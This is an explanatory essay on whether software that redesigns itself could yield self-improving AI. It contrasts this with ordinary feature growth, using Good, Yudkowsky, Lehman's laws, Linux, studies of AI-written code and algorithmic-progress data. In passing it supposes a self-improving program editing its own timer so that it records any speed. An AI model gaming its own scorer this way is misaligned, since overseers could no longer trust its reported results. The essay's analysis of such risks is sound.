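# Software that redesigns itself: can it yield a self-improving AI, and how does it differ from software that only gains features?

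## The question and the terms it needs

In recursive self-improvement, a program improves the part of itself that makes improvements, so each round of changes may leave it better equipped for the next. Scientists have discussed the idea since at least the early 1960s, mostly as a possible route to machines far more able than people. Ordinary software has also changed enormously since then, but programmers write the new versions, which do more and usually need faster computers. People have often argued two separate questions as one. The first is whether any of that growth has made programs more intelligent. The second is whether a program that could redesign itself would develop differently.

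### Lanier and Kurzweil

They were mixed together in an exchange on the website Edge in 2000 and 2001. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, objected to the belief that faster hardware would bring superintelligent machines more or less by itself. He accepted Moore's law, under which computing power at a given price doubled about every year and a half. But his *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) described "a reverse Moore's Law" in software. As processors got faster and memory got cheaper, programs became slower and more bloated until they had used up the gain. He admitted that this was not entirely fair, since speech recognition and machine translation had improved and programmers were learning to run larger databases and networks. But he complained that the core techniques of software had not kept up with the hardware.

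Lanier's main example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them by content. Around 1990 the indexing took about an hour. Ten years later it ran overnight, on a laptop with more speed and capacity in every respect. Lanier gave several causes. Many algorithms (step-by-step methods for solving a problem) need far more than twice the time when the problem doubles in size. The parts of a computer improve at different rates, and in his case disks had grown faster than the connections that read them. Large programs also accumulate old code, written in different contexts, that fits together badly. He called such software brittle because it breaks before it bends. Programmers under pressure to finish the next version also seldom spend time making later programmers' work easier. He thought that many of these failings might appear even if something other than a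 human wrote the code.

The example is weaker than it looks, because a program that takes ten hours to index ten times as many files has not become worse at indexing. Lanier did not say how many files either laptop held. Users can fairly complain when they buy a faster computer and wait longer, but the wait doesn't measure the quality of the software.

Lanier asked whether software is unwieldy only because people make mistakes, or whether the difficulty is intrinsic. If it is intrinsic, an AI that wrote its own successor would run into it too. He tentatively leaned towards thinking it is intrinsic, by analogy with living things. Software and living things both build up in layers, with slow-changing layers (such as an operating system) underneath fast-changing ones (such as an application), and in every case he knew of, the layer that could change fast could not change very much. Germs, for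 example, adapt quickly to new drugs but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He also objected that somebody would have to write the software that starts a chain of self-design, and nobody had shown any sign of being able to.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose field was pattern recognition, replied in July 2001 with *One Half of an Argument*, which invited Lanier to try getting real work done on a fifteen-year-old computer. Kurzweil argued that programs responded slowly because users kept demanding more functions, and that faster processors would soon remove the delays if users stopped adding functions. In 1985, he wrote, a $5,000 speech recognition package had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, needed three hours of training, could not handle continuous speech and was not very accurate. In 2001, a $50 package had a vocabulary of 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and handled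 continuous speech. He also wrote that programmers had become more productive, since his teams of three or four people did in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people a year or more 25 years earlier. He estimated that software productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled about every year.

The speech figures are better evidence than the indexing story because they concern a problem that the older program could not solve. But an unknown share of the gain came from better hardware rather than better software. Over those sixteen years, the hardware available for a given price improved about 1,600-fold if it doubled at Lanier's rate, or about 65,000-fold if it doubled every year, the rate Kurzweil gave for 2001. The productivity estimate rests on Kurzweil's experience with his own teams. It may well be right, but programmers who work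 faster may only be adding features faster.

Lanier and Kurzweil disagreed flatly about whether evolution can speed up, which is the point of dispute that matters most for self-improving programs. Lanier thought that evolution had always been very slow. Kurzweil answered that an evolutionary process accelerates because each stage introduces more powerful methods for creating the next. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), Lanier had already objected that exponential growth in nature meets limits, as when dinosaurs grew ever larger in an arms race that eventually stopped. Neither man could point to a program that had improved its own means of improvement. Kurzweil's plan for machine intelligence did not need one, since he expected researchers to work out the human brain's methods and copy them.

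### Good's argument and the seed AI

The idea that machines might take over the designing is older than this exchange. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), an article that many writers cite as 1965. The philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the reasoning more fully, and Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplies the fourth of these steps:

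1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. If people designed the ultraintelligent machine, then it lies within what people can design, and so it could design a machine better than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, and to the one after that. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

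Chalmers adds that each machine must actually do what it is capable of, which a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention could stop. He also separates this argument about growing intelligence from one about growing speed, in which AI designers run on faster and faster processors and so finish each design sooner; either kind of growth could happen without the other.

The argument starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone, so it doesn't explain how to build one. Good had described how he thought this would happen in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spend many times more to reach that of a human baby, and educate the result. Once the machine had learned how it was built, they would have it design a successor that was bigger and much cheaper for its size. He guessed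 this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it did not.

The argument also doesn't settle how much better each machine would be. Suppose the first redesign gains 10 points on some scale, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. An explosion requires the further premise that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system. Growth models represent a related uncertainty with *r*, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

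Good's machine designs a successor, whereas the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a program that rebuilds itself. In a 1999 mailing-list message, *Re: AI*, he claimed to have invented the term "seed AI", which he defined as an AI that understands its own source code (the text of its program) and can rewrite both that code and its overall design. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or can create nanotechnology.

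In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Yudkowsky drew a more useful distinction, between weak and strong self-improvement. He divided any improving process into an improver and a content base, which is what the improver works on. Human culture is his example of weak self-improvement. Its content base is knowledge, which grows exponentially because it makes further knowledge easier to acquire, but the brains that do the work have stayed about the same. In strong self-improvement, changes to the content base also make the improver more intelligent. He knew of no process in nature that worked this way.

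Yudkowsky thought that human programmers would do nearly all the improving in the early stages, and that nobody could rely on exponential growth from an unintelligent core. He saw recursive self-improvement as a consequence of having built a seed AI, "not a cheap way to achieve AI". A later wiki definition on LessWrong, a discussion site he founded, omits this caution and describes a seed AI that would probably begin with minimal intelligence and reach human level over many rewrites.

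### Models, scaffolds, improvers and scorers

A traditional program is a list of instructions, and people change it by editing those instructions. The builders of a language model write a program that contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, but they don't set the weights by hand. A training process adjusts them using a large amount of text until the program is good at predicting what comes next. After training, the weights stay fixed unless someone trains the model again.

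Such a model takes in text and returns text. To make it do a job, such as fixing a software bug, programmers surround it with ordinary code that supplies its instructions (prompts), lets it use tools, stores notes for later and controls the order of steps. This code is the scaffold, the trained model it calls is the base model, and the two together make an agent. An agent can edit its scaffold easily because a scaffold is only text, while changing the weights takes another round of training. In Lanier's terms, the scaffold is a fast layer on top of a slow one, so his doubt about how far fast layers can change applies to it.

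In any such system, the improver is whatever proposes and makes changes. The scorer is the test or measure used to decide whether a change stays. In a software company, the programmers are the improver, and the scorer is a loose mixture of tests, managers and sales.

Self-modification is a program changing its own code or parameters (its adjustable numbers), for better or worse. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy notes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) that some computer viruses modify themselves to escape detection without changing their underlying algorithm. Self-improvement is self-modification that raises a measured score. Recursive self-improvement is self-improvement that also makes the improver better, so that later rounds can gain from earlier ones.

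Yampolskiy also requires a truly recursive system to escape diminishing returns, with improvements that grow more substantial over time. This makes the most disputed prediction part of the definition, and it seems better to leave the size of later gains open and measure it. One of his own examples shows how self-improvement can stall. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run, and an optimising compiler also rearranges them to run faster. If an optimising compiler optimises its own code, it might become 20% faster after the first pass, 3% faster after the second, and soon no faster at all. It then works more quickly, but it finds no optimisations that it couldn't have found before.

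### Four questions to ask of any program

Changes to software can be compared by asking what may be changed, who proposes the change, who judges it, and whether it makes later changes better. These questions can be applied to three examples: a word processor whose makers add a grammar checker, an indexing program like Lanier's that tries different settings overnight and keeps the fastest, and a version of that indexer that may also rewrite the code it uses to test settings.

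| | Word processor that gains features | Indexer that tunes its settings | Indexer that rewrites its tuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may change | Any of the code | A few numbers | The numbers, and the code that picks them |
| Who proposes | Programmers | A fixed tuning routine | The current version of the tuning routine |
| Who judges | Programmers, managers, buyers | A timer | A timer, if the program cannot alter it |
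| Are later changes better? | Not because of the new features; old code may make them harder | No, the tuner stays the same | Perhaps |

The word processor is the least like a seed AI, but it has the most freedom to change. Its history is one of feature growth, in which programmers add functions without having to change how the program solves problems or how anyone improves it. The tuning indexer improves itself slightly, then stops when it has found the best settings it can reach.

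Resolving the "perhaps" in the last column takes an experiment in which the old tuner and the new one get the same untuned indexer and the same amount of time, to see which makes it faster. A faster indexer alone doesn't show that the new tuner is better, since the old one might have reached the same speed. The timer needs checking too, because a program that can edit its own timer can make it record any speed. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design, replaces the timer with a mathematical proof that the change is worth making.

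Much real work doesn't fit in a single column, because an AI proposes some changes and people propose others. Yampolskiy classes such teams as indirect recursive improvement, but hesitates to call the ordinary case self-improvement because the human scientists involved do not improve.

### From intelligence to capability

The claim that ordinary programs have grown without becoming more intelligent cannot be tested as it stands, because people disagree about what would count as more intelligent. Lanier argued that when a computer passes for a person in conversation, the computer may have become smarter or the person may have become less so. He observed that people already borrow money they do not need in order to look good to credit-rating programs. If that explanation is always available, no performance can show that a program has become smarter. Kurzweil made the opposite complaint, that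 people stop calling something AI as soon as a program achieves it. Chalmers's argument requires comparing the intelligence of different systems, so he assumed for the sake of argument that a measure exists and proposed to judge by behaviour alone.

Capability is a narrower idea, meaning how hard a problem a program can solve, measured on stated tasks. Yampolskiy writes that two programs that do the same job can be compared by the time and memory they use, their error rates, and how close they come to the best possible answer. He notes that general-purpose software is harder to compare because a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, so he falls back on IQ tests adapted for machines. A list of stated tasks is less ambitious than such a test and misses whatever is not on it, but people who disagree about whether machines think can still agree on the score.

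By this measure, a word processor may gain hundreds of functions without gaining any capability. The speech and translation programs that Lanier conceded are the obvious place to look for a gain. The remaining problem is to find how much of that gain is algorithmic progress, which is the gain from better methods on the same hardware. Kurzweil's two prices can't show this, so someone would have to run the 1985 and 2001 speech recognisers on the same computer.

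## Records of how ordinary software grows

Size is much easier to record than capability, and researchers have been counting the parts of programs for over half a century. The best-known early record is of OS/360, IBM's mainframe operating system. Meir Lehman studied IBM's programming process in 1968, and he and his colleagues later plotted the size of about 26 successive releases. The system grew smoothly up to release 21, apart from a small ripple. Then its size began to fluctuate, and IBM split it into two successors. The smooth growth was surprising because nobody had set out to control the system's size.

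### Lehman's laws

Lehman turned such regularities into "laws of software evolution", and there were eight of them by the time of Lehman, Ramil and colleagues' *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution* (1997). They cover programs that do a job in the real world, such as running a payroll, and leave out programs that only have to satisfy a fixed specification. Three of them bear on whether software gets better as it grows:

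- **Continuing change (1974).** Programmers must keep adapting a program, or it becomes steadily less satisfactory.
- **Increasing complexity (1974).** A program becomes more complex as it changes, unless someone works to prevent this.
- **Continuing growth (1980).** Programmers must keep adding functions to keep users satisfied.

The first law holds because programs depend on assumptions. A payroll program assumes a set of tax rules, so when the rules change, the program becomes wrong even though nobody has touched it. Installing a program also changes the work around it, which creates new demands. In the 1974 wording, reprinted in the survey *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (2013), the changes continue until it is cheaper to replace the system with a new or restructured one.

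In the 1990s, Lehman's group tested the laws on Fastwire, a financial transaction system that the company Logica had installed at about a hundred sites. Over five years and 21 releases, Fastwire grew from 977 modules (the units into which programmers divide a program) to 2,699. The growth came in jumps. Version 2 added 367 modules, and version 7 added 381, the largest increase, when the system was already more than twice its original size. The group left out most releases that only repaired faults, which affects the shape of the growth curve but not its start or end. They concluded that the data support the laws or, more precisely, do not contradict them.

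Lehman and colleagues counted modules rather than lines of code because a module usually has its own job. They called the count a coarse indicator of what a system can do. It does not measure how difficult those jobs are.

*Lehman ‘laws’ of software evolution* (2019), a post on the blog Shape of Code, says that Lehman's laws "have not stood the test of more data". The laws of continuing change and continuing growth have done better in later tests than the laws about the rate of growth, but they are also the hardest to refute. People tend to stop using a program that nobody updates, so the programs left to study are mostly the ones that kept changing.

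### The Linux kernel

The Linux kernel was a harder test. It is the central part of an operating system that Linus Torvalds began and hundreds of other programmers, many of them unpaid, extended. Wladyslaw Turski, one of Lehman's co-authors, had proposed that a system's growth per release falls with the square of its size, so a system twice as large would gain a quarter as much. In *Evolution in Open Source Software* (2000), Godfrey and Tu expected Linux to slow down in this way because its volunteers planned so little.

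They measured 96 versions of the kernel. The first official release, in March 1994, had about 165,000 lines of code, and by January 2000 there were about 2.2 million. Leaving out comments and blank lines, they found that this curve fitted the experimental releases very closely:

*Y* = 0.21*X*² + 252*X* + 90,055

Here *Y* is the number of lines and *X* is the number of days since the first release. The slope of the curve gives Linux's rate of growth, which rises from about 250 lines a day at the start to more than 1,100 a day by January 2000. Few other open-source systems have sped up in this way, and many grow at a roughly steady rate.

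Most of the new code supported more hardware rather than making the kernel better at its central tasks. Device drivers made up more than 60% of the system. Each driver translates a common request into instructions for one kind of hardware, such as a particular network card, and drivers tend to stay in the kernel after their hardware has fallen out of use, in case somebody still needs them. Other large parts supported particular processors. The code for scheduling work and managing memory was only a small fraction of the total. A working copy of Linux was likely to use between 15% and 50% of the source files.

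This also explains how Linux could grow faster without refuting the law of increasing complexity. Drivers are largely independent of one another, so the hundreds that already exist need not make the next one harder to add. The number of contributors had also grown, to over 300 credited names by 2000, and more people can write more code even if each change takes longer. Godfrey and Tu did not measure how much effort each change took, which would show whether the kernel had become harder to improve.

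### Wirth's law

The computer scientist Niklaus Wirth complained in *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995) that programs had grown much faster than their usefulness. Around 1970, a text editor could fit into 8,000 bytes of storage and a compiler into 32 kilobytes. By 1995, editors needed a hundred times as much, and compilers and operating systems needed megabytes. Yet editors still inserted, deleted and moved text, and compilers still translated programs. Wirth also repeated a half-joking law, now known as Wirth's law, that software gets slower more rapidly than hardware gets faster. He credited it to his colleague Martin Reiser, as jmoiron notes in *Wirth's Revenge*.

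Wirth blamed vendors for adopting almost any feature that users wanted and selling all the features as one block, so that every customer paid for functions that few of them used. He also blamed time pressure, which led designers to patch poor designs when they should have rethought them. He thought the best revisions make a program simpler, but that they were extremely rare because they take a lot of thought and bring little reward.

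Wirth also had a working counterexample in Oberon, a system he built with Jürg Gutknecht between 1986 and 1989. Its core, including an editor and a compiler, took up less than 200 kilobytes, and programmers could add modules as needed. Oberon shows that much of the bulk was avoidable, at least for users who could accept a basic system that displayed only text. Some of the bulk may still have been necessary, since Wirth himself acknowledged that faster hardware had led vendors to take on more complex problems, which need more complex programs.

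Wirth's figures also measure memory, while the law is about speed. Testing the law would require timing the same small task, such as starting a program or displaying a typed letter, on successive versions running on the computers of their day, and Wirth gives no such timings. Lanier claimed in 2000 that computers responded to a keypress more slowly than they had fifteen years earlier, but he gave no measurements either. Programs plainly came to need more memory, but there is weaker support for the claim that they became slower on newer machines.

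### Whether software ages

If each change makes a program harder to change again, its improvement may slow however clever its programmers are. Godfrey and Tu credit the software engineer David Parnas with the metaphor of decay for software that grows more brittle over time. They also describe an attempt by Stephen Eick and colleagues to measure decay in a large telephone switching system. One warning sign was that repairing a single fault commonly required changes to many files. Linux had no fault records detailed enough for such a test, but Godfrey and Tu mention that the maintainers of the Perl programming language had begun a massive redesign because they found the existing system almost unmaintainable.

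The economist Robin Hanson has made the broader claim that systems lose flexibility as they adapt. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagreed on his own blog, where readers gave examples for both sides in the comments on *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?* Andre Vellino supported Hanson with the example of Nortel's telephone switching software, in which almost everything depended on everything else. To add a feature, programmers would copy a colleague's code and change the parts they understood, which spread hidden faults. Nortel tried to reorganise the code, but one director compared the job to changing the wheels on a moving lorry.

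Lemire replied that change and ageing are different. He said that some organisms are effectively immortal although their cells are constantly replaced, and that most code he had updated for many years had been rewritten several times. Linux began as a weekend project for one type of computer and now runs on phones, televisions and supercomputers, which he took as proof that it had become far more flexible. A reader called Alex objected that changing an interface (the agreed way two parts of a program communicate) was once easy but now means dealing with hundreds of drivers and millions of installed copies. Lemire answered that preserving compatibility with all of them is a choice.

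Lemire and Alex were both right about Linux, because they meant different things by flexibility. Lemire meant how many uses a system can serve, and Alex meant how easy it is to make the next change. A program that redesigns itself depends on changes being easy, and serving many uses tends to make them harder.

Vellino thought that a really smart self-redesigning program would avoid or solve the problem of aging, and some of the causes might go away. An AI that could keep all of its code in view would not need to copy parts it did not understand, and if its working time cost little, it could make the simplifying rewrites whose absence Wirth regretted. This is consistent with Lehman's second law, under which complexity rises unless someone works to reduce it.

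Other causes would remain. People and other programs would still rely on the old interfaces, and a scorer that measures only performance on today's tasks would reject a rewrite that simplifies the code without raising the score, even if it would have made later improvements easier. The argument applies more directly to an agent's scaffold than to its base model's weights, because a developer can train new weights without patching the old ones.

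### What AI-written code has added

AI systems already write a good deal of ordinary software, which gives some evidence of what happens when code takes less work to write. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and applied it to the work of 160,097 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States.

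Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, asked how much finished software developers produce with AI coding tools. They followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through several stages of work. A developer saves a batch of changes as a commit, opens a pull request to ask for changes to be merged into a project, and packages a version for users as a release. The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work on a task unattended.

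The researchers could not simply compare adopters with other developers, because someone who appeared not to use AI might be using it privately. They therefore matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, and compared how the output of each changed. These are the estimated effects of the first two generations, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
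|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Across all three generations of tools combined, commits rose by about 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. The figure for releases includes no contribution from autonomous agents, which could not publish releases themselves. It also averages over large differences between tools, with releases rising by 29% among adopters of the interactive agent Claude Code but hardly at all among adopters of two rival products. These estimates are imprecise, however, and different kinds of developer may have chosen each tool.

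Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which people at each stage combine what arrives from the previous stage with their own effort. If the incoming material grows by a factor *A* and human effort stays the same, the output of the stage grows by this factor:

[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

*θ* measures how strongly output responds to the incoming material, and *σ* measures how easily extra material can replace human effort. The autocomplete results fit best with *θ* at about 0.75 and *σ* at about 0.25, which gives *ρ* = −3. As *A* grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and the whole expression approaches 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59. So even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only about 59%, unless people worked more or AI took over some of their work.

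That "unless" matters because the limit holds for a fixed division of labour, and AI has begun to take over more of the work. When the researchers applied the same numbers to interactive agents, the model predicted far too small a rise in files, commits and pull requests, which is consistent with the agents helping directly at those stages. The researchers call their model highly stylised.

Developers also choose when to adopt a tool, and may do so just as they become busy. To see how much this mattered, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. GitHub Pro subscribers showed no lasting increase in commits. Adopters of Docker, a packaging tool that may itself save time, made 23% more, compared with 109% more for adopters of interactive agents. The other limits are harder to remove. The main data cover only public projects, and AI tends to write wordy code, which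 inflates line counts but does not explain the rise in pull requests and releases.

Users have not obviously benefited so far. The same researchers looked at the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications has increased since mid-2025, sharply at Apple and Chrome and hardly at all at SourceForge. But total use of new applications in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four. The extra applications may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't show which. These figures exclude software that companies write for their own use.

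Python packages began to have more frequent releases before modern AI coding tools existed, so AI cannot explain all of the increase. Packages created in 2014 had 6 releases in their first year, compared with about 13 for those created after ChatGPT appeared. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026), an analysis published by the research company Answer.AI, puts the figure at 10 for packages created in 2019, before those tools were available.

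### One company's attempt to double its output

Private companies are harder to study, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of a mid-sized firm that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. During that time the firm's code grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines.

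The firm reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, then subtracted the change among other developers at the firm whose AI use stayed the same that month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.46. About 12% of the increase came immediately at adoption, and the rest built up as developers used the tools more.

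The size of the effect is uncertain. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave smaller estimates that were not statistically significant. Productive developers may also use AI more because they have more to write. Because this firm did not limit spending on AI tools, He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Pull requests per developer more than doubled for both new features and repairs. He and colleagues take these increases as evidence that developers did not game the target, but add that none of their checks measures how much the extra code accomplishes.

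Comparing the firm's older and newer code gives a rough test of whether software ageing affects AI tools too. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the estimated increase was 12%, and the data were also consistent with no increase. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only cause. Still, this is some evidence that AI tools of 2025 and early 2026 had trouble with old code, as people do.

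Code review changed as much as code writing. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of the firm's pull requests. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, so quality did not suddenly collapse, but that measure misses faults that take a long time to appear.

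Public projects show a similar pattern. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviews that took place. The results are less clear-cut for open-source AI research and development projects, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers. AI-assisted pull requests there typically had a human review rate about 8 percentage points lower than others, but weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap. However, among contributors classed as operating fleets of agents, the human review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

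### What size and features leave out

None of these counts measures capability. A new driver lets Linux work with one more device, which is useful, but it usually solves the same kind of problem as earlier drivers. A better method may solve a harder problem with less code than the old one needed. For a language model, a count of lines of code also leaves out the weights.

Counting features has the same weakness. In 1998, the technology columnist Slater wrote that personal computers probably had enough processing power for a truly useful writing assistant, but that nobody seemed able to write the software. He thought the grammar checkers of the time were poor because programmers did not understand enough about the meaning of language. A list of features would have included a grammar checker whether or not it understood meaning, so counting features would have missed that improvement.

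Faster programming is a different matter because it concerns those who improve the software. The developers in the study by He and colleagues produced more changes than before, and AI proposed most of them. But the developers used AI tools built by other companies to write customer-support software, and writing more of it did not improve the tools.

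## Old and new algorithms run on the same hardware

When an old program and a new one run on the same computer, any difference in their performance comes from the software. Researchers have made this comparison, or something close to it, for many programs, and found that software has improved greatly on some problems and hardly at all on others.

### Splitting a gain between hardware and software

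Linear programming, for example, can help a factory manager decide how much of each product to make with limited machines and materials. A program called a solver finds the most profitable plan. In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reported a case from the mathematician Martin Grötschel in which a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 took about a minute in 2003.

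Eighty-two years is about 43 million minutes, so the total gain was about 43 million-fold. Processors had become roughly 1,000 times faster, which leaves a factor of about 43,000 for better methods. The same factors give the times for an old method on a new computer and a new method on an old one:

| | 1988 computer | 2003 computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 methods | 82 years | 30 days |
| 2003 methods | 17 hours | 1 minute |

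The speedups from hardware and software multiply, so the fair way to compare them is to count tenfold gains. Hardware contributed three and software about 4.6, so software's share was about 60%.

PCAST concluded that algorithms had far outpaced processors "in many areas". But *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) points out that PCAST's evidence came from linear solvers alone. Even for solvers, a single problem may be unusual. In 2022 Thorsten Koch and colleagues published a broader comparison of solvers from about 2001 and 2020. Hardware had become about 20 times faster, and better methods multiplied that gain by about 9 for linear programming and about 50 for integer programming, in which some of the answers must be whole numbers. These averages understate the change, because the new solvers solved in seconds some problems that the old ones could not finish in any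 reasonable time.

Better chess software produces better moves as well as faster ones. IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In a 2020 LessWrong post, Hippke estimated that the modern chess program Stockfish could play at Deep Blue's level on a desktop computer from 1994. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) examined six areas, including chess, and found that the gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as the gains from hardware.

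### Textbook algorithms

Solvers and chess programs attract a lot of skilled attention, so they may not be typical. To avoid choosing examples by hand, Sherry and Thompson took 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks and traced their history through more than 1,100 research papers. The algorithms in each family all solve the same problem, and only methods that guarantee an exact answer were included.

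They did not time any programs. They worked out how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem in the worst case. For example, a method that compares every item in a list with every other takes about a trillion steps for a million items. A method whose steps grow in proportion to *n* log *n*, where *n* is the number of items, takes about 20 million, or 50,000 times fewer. For a thousand items, the saving is only about 100-fold. The same discovery is therefore worth much more to somebody with a large problem:

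| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Improvement varied widely around the median. Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because somebody replaced a method whose steps grew exponentially. One example is arranging data in a tree so that the average search is as short as possible. The obvious method takes exponential time, which makes it too slow for large problems on any foreseeable computer. In 1971, Donald Knuth found a method whose time grows with the cube of the problem size, and Hu and Tucker found one whose time grows as *n* log *n*.

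Counting steps could mislead if newer methods took fewer steps in theory but had a large fixed overhead. Sherry and Thompson checked this for the 65% of algorithm families where they could reconstruct the full count, and found almost no such effect. Matrix multiplication, which combines two tables of numbers into a third, is an exception, because the methods that are fastest in theory have such huge overheads that nobody seems to use them.

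Some of the families that did not improve had already reached a theoretical limit. Sorting a list by comparing its items needs at least about *n* log *n* comparisons in the worst case, and merge sort reached that limit in the 1940s. An AI that redesigned its own sorting routine could not beat the limit either, although it could sometimes avoid it by using extra information about the items. Other families may not have improved because researchers neglected them. Sherry and Thompson also found that the rate of improvement had fallen since the 1970s, perhaps because researchers had already found the easier improvements or had moved on to approximate methods.

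### Compilers and unused speed

Compilers have improved slowly by comparison. In the late 1990s the computer scientist Todd Proebsting proposed testing this by running a program with the compiler's optimisations switched on and then off. He assumed that the optimised version would typically run about four times faster and that researchers had worked on optimisation for 36 years. That is a doubling every 18 years, or about 4% a year, while hardware was improving by about 60% a year. The figures are rough and leave out other benefits of compilers, such as letting people write programs in more convenient languages.

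Rewriting a program can also speed it up far more than compilers do. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), Charles Leiserson and colleagues multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on a single 18-core computer. A simple Python program took about seven hours. The same method took about 40 minutes in Java and nine minutes in C. They then divided the work among the cores, rearranged it to suit the computer's fast memory, and used instructions that process several numbers at once. The final version took 0.41 seconds, making it more than 60,000 times faster than the Python program.

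This supports part of the complaint behind Wirth's law, since a programmer can easily lose several generations of hardware progress by writing convenient but slow code. A program that rewrote itself could recover some of that loss. But the final version already used about 40% of the computer's peak speed, so further rewrites of the same method could have made it at most about 2.5 times as fast.

### A common scale for AI models

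AI is harder to compare over long periods because any one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) soon stops being useful. Early models fail all of it, and a few years later the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that each score follows a curve:

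score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers fitted all the values together, so they can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests.

The scale is anchored by setting *D* to 0 and *α* to 1 for WinoGrande, a test of common sense in language. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a capability of 1.60, so the formula gives it 83% on WinoGrande. GPT-5 has 2.65, which gives 93%. Harder benchmarks separate the two models better than this old test does.

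The research organisation Epoch AI publishes this scale in different units as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps its own version. The ECI is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the highest score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, have raised the record by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The best models without this training had gained about 6 points a year. No model beat Claude Fable 5 in July or August 2026, but Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September, almost exactly on the trend line.

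The speed-up looks real, but its size and breadth are less certain. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that progress rose from about 8 points a year to 15 around April 2024, though the new rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times the old one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a speed-up on three of four measures. The exception was a measure that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

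A single capability score also leaves out models' particular strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that used images.

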